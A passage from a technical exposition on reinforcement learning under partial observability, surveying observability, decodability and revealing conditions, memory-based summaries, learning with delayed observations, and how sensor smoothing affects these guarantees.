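*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same result for agents that don't know the model. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) covers agents that must also satisfy constraints. If the filter is stable, the errors in the reward and in the set of policies that meet the constraints shrink geometrically as the window gets longer.

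### Observations that reveal the state

Observability also makes planning easier. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in time

$$H\,(OA)^{C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\eta^4}$$

where $O$ is the number of possible observations and $C$ is a constant. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the running time is quasipolynomial, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability.

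The condition can fail even when any two states give different readings on average. Suppose a sensor always reads "hot" in state 1 and "cold" in state 2, and reads either with equal probability in state 3. An agent that is certain it is in state 3 expects the same readings as one that assigns equal probability to states 1 and 2, so $\eta = 0$. Observability always fails if there are fewer possible observations than states.

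In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove a similar result with a weaker condition. They require a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. For the hot-and-cold sensor, the rule can guess randomly between states 1 and 3 when the observation is "hot", and between states 2 and 3 when it is "cold". It is then right half the time in every state, so $\rho = 0.5$.

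Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. With $\rho = 0.1$, 44 steps are enough for 99% certainty. The agent could ignore everything before a right guess, but it doesn't know which guesses are right, so the algorithm tracks the probability that the latest right guess was made zero, one, two or more steps ago. The filter doesn't need to be stable. The best $\rho$ is also easy to compute, while finding the best $\eta$ is NP-hard.

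Randomly guessing which of its two states the lock is in is right half the time, so even the lock meets this condition. That makes sense because the theorem is about planning with a known model, and the lock is easy to open when you know the code.

For agents that must learn the model, Liu and colleagues require observations to be "weakly revealing". In the simplest version, any two mixtures of states with no states in common must give different distributions of observations. A constant $\alpha$ measures how different they are. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, picks the one with the highest achievable expected reward, and follows that model's best policy. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but its computation is still exponential in the worst case.

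If one observation doesn't reveal the state, the next $m$ observations together may, as two successive joint angles reveal a speed. The number of episodes needed then depends on $A^m$, and Liu and colleagues prove that some exponential growth with $m$ is unavoidable. The agent also has to use the observations well. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) constructs a lock that meets the condition with $m = 2$, but an agent that only guesses the code still needs exponentially many attempts.

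Liu and colleagues' condition concerns future observations, which help an agent learn the model but arrive too late for the present decision. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the last $m$ observations and the actions between them to determine the present state exactly. The noiseless tank meets this condition with $m = 3$. The window is then a Markov state, so ordinary reinforcement learning works on it. The number of samples grows like $(OA)^m$, and the worst case requires at least $A^m$.

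For a corridor with four observations and two actions that needs a window of 16, $(OA)^m$ is about 280 trillion, although an agent needs to store only one bit to solve the corridor. Efroni and colleagues can remove the dependence on $O$ if the agent chooses from a suitable set of value functions, but the factor $A^m$ remains.

### Summaries that predict well enough

These results are mostly about windows. The test that Sinha and Mahajan give for a lossless summary also applies to recurrent memory, and it has an approximate version. A summary is an approximate information state if it comes with a model whose error in the expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ and whose error in the distribution of the summary's next value is at most $\delta$. An agent that plans as though the summary were a Markov state then loses at most

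$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2}\right]$$

This form of the bound measures $\delta$ as a sum of absolute differences. The terms $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values in the agent's own calculation. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10.

The test also suggests a way to train memory. Sinha and Mahajan describe a recurrent Q-learning agent with an extra training loss, $\lambda\varepsilon^2 + (1-\lambda)\delta^2$, which penalises both prediction errors. It did significantly better than the same agent without this loss in the larger grid mazes tested.

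But the theorem requires small errors after every possible history, while training reduces the average error on the histories the agent has seen. In the lock, a memory that stores nothing and always predicts a reward of 0 is wrong about once in a million random attempts, so its average error is tiny. Its error after the correct sequence is still 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Why delay doesn't make learning exponentially harder

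Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* that problems with delayed observations fall outside the usual tractable classes. Each new observation reveals an exact past state, but what that state implies about the present depends on the transitions, which the agent still has to learn.

Problems with delayed observations would fit Liu and colleagues' class if the state were enlarged to the whole list from $s_{t-\Delta}$ to $s_t$, because the current observation and the next $\Delta$ observations reveal that list exactly. But with 100 states and a delay of five steps, there are $100^6$, or a trillion, such lists, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

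Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that the augmented state's transitions depend only on the ordinary one-step transitions and the distribution of delays. With 100 states and 4 actions, the agent has to learn 400 one-step distributions for each time step, rather than one for each of the 102,400 augmented states. As with DA-Dreamer, the late observations arrive in time for training.

The clicking lock works the same way. If each click comes three steps late, the agent doesn't immediately know whether an action was right, but it can keep guessing and use the completed record to find where it went wrong. It still needs at most 31 attempts.

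Chen and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy that faces the same delay. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$, their bound is

$$D^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

where $D$ is one more than the longest delay and is at most $H$. They assume finitely many states and actions, and observations that arrive in order, at most one per step. The delay may depend on the state and action, but must not give away the next state. The flying robot's WiFi connection would break the assumption about order.

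In 2026, Lee and Jamieson, in *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning*, improved the bound to

$$H\sqrt{D S A K}$$

and proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For episodes of 100 steps and $D = 10$, this is 1,000 times smaller than the earlier bound. The average loss per episode is proportional to $\sqrt{D/K}$, so an agent with twice the delay needs about twice as many episodes to reach the same average loss. This agrees with the maze experiments, where Delayed-Q also learned a one-step model and its training time grew linearly with the delay.

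The other two obstacles remain. Planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation in Chen and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with the delay. The delay can also keep the agent from getting information in time to use it. Suppose a coin lands at step 1 and the agent has to name the result at step 6. With a delay of five steps, it sees the coin just in time, but with a delay of six it has to guess. Chen and colleagues prove that one more step of delay can cause such a loss at any delay.

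They also study observations that never arrive. The agent can then learn from a transition only if it observes the states before and after it. If each state is observed with a small probability $\lambda$, their regret bound grows in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$.

### What smoothing changes

None of these theorems is specifically about smoothing, so we have to infer its effect from their conditions. Suppose a quantity can be any whole number from 0 to 9, and the sensor reports the average of its last three values. The enlarged state is the list of those three values. There are 1,000 possible lists but only 28 possible averages, so observability fails even without noise.

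Dobson and colleagues' condition still holds, but only barely. As many as 75 lists give the same average, so the best guessing rule has $\rho = 1/75$. This makes the exponent in their planning time 75 times as large as it would be if the sensor showed the whole list.

A slow sensor that weakens rapid changes without cancelling them should reduce $\alpha$ in Liu and colleagues' condition. Their guarantee would then require more episodes, but only polynomially more. If the kernel cancels a pattern completely, as a moving average can, $\alpha$ may be zero. In that case, the guarantee applies only if the dynamics reveal the pattern over several steps.

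The two-state chain shows how smoothing can affect a window of observations. Suppose its states are 0 and 1, and an exact sensor replaces the noisy one and reports the average of the last two states. The reading is 1/2 if the chain has just switched. Otherwise, it is 0 or 1 and reveals the state. From then on, the agent can track the state with a single stored bit, which it flips at every reading of 1/2.

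A window of readings reveals the chain's state only if it includes a step at which the chain stayed put. A window of $m$ readings has no such step with probability $0.95^m$, and the agent then has even odds of guessing the state. The window needs 104 readings to bring the expected error in the belief down to 0.005, compared with at most 13 for the noisy sensor without smoothing. Efroni and colleagues' condition fails for every $m$, because the chain can keep switching for any number of steps. If it switches at every step, every reading is 1/2, and the agent can't tell which state the chain is in even from the full history.
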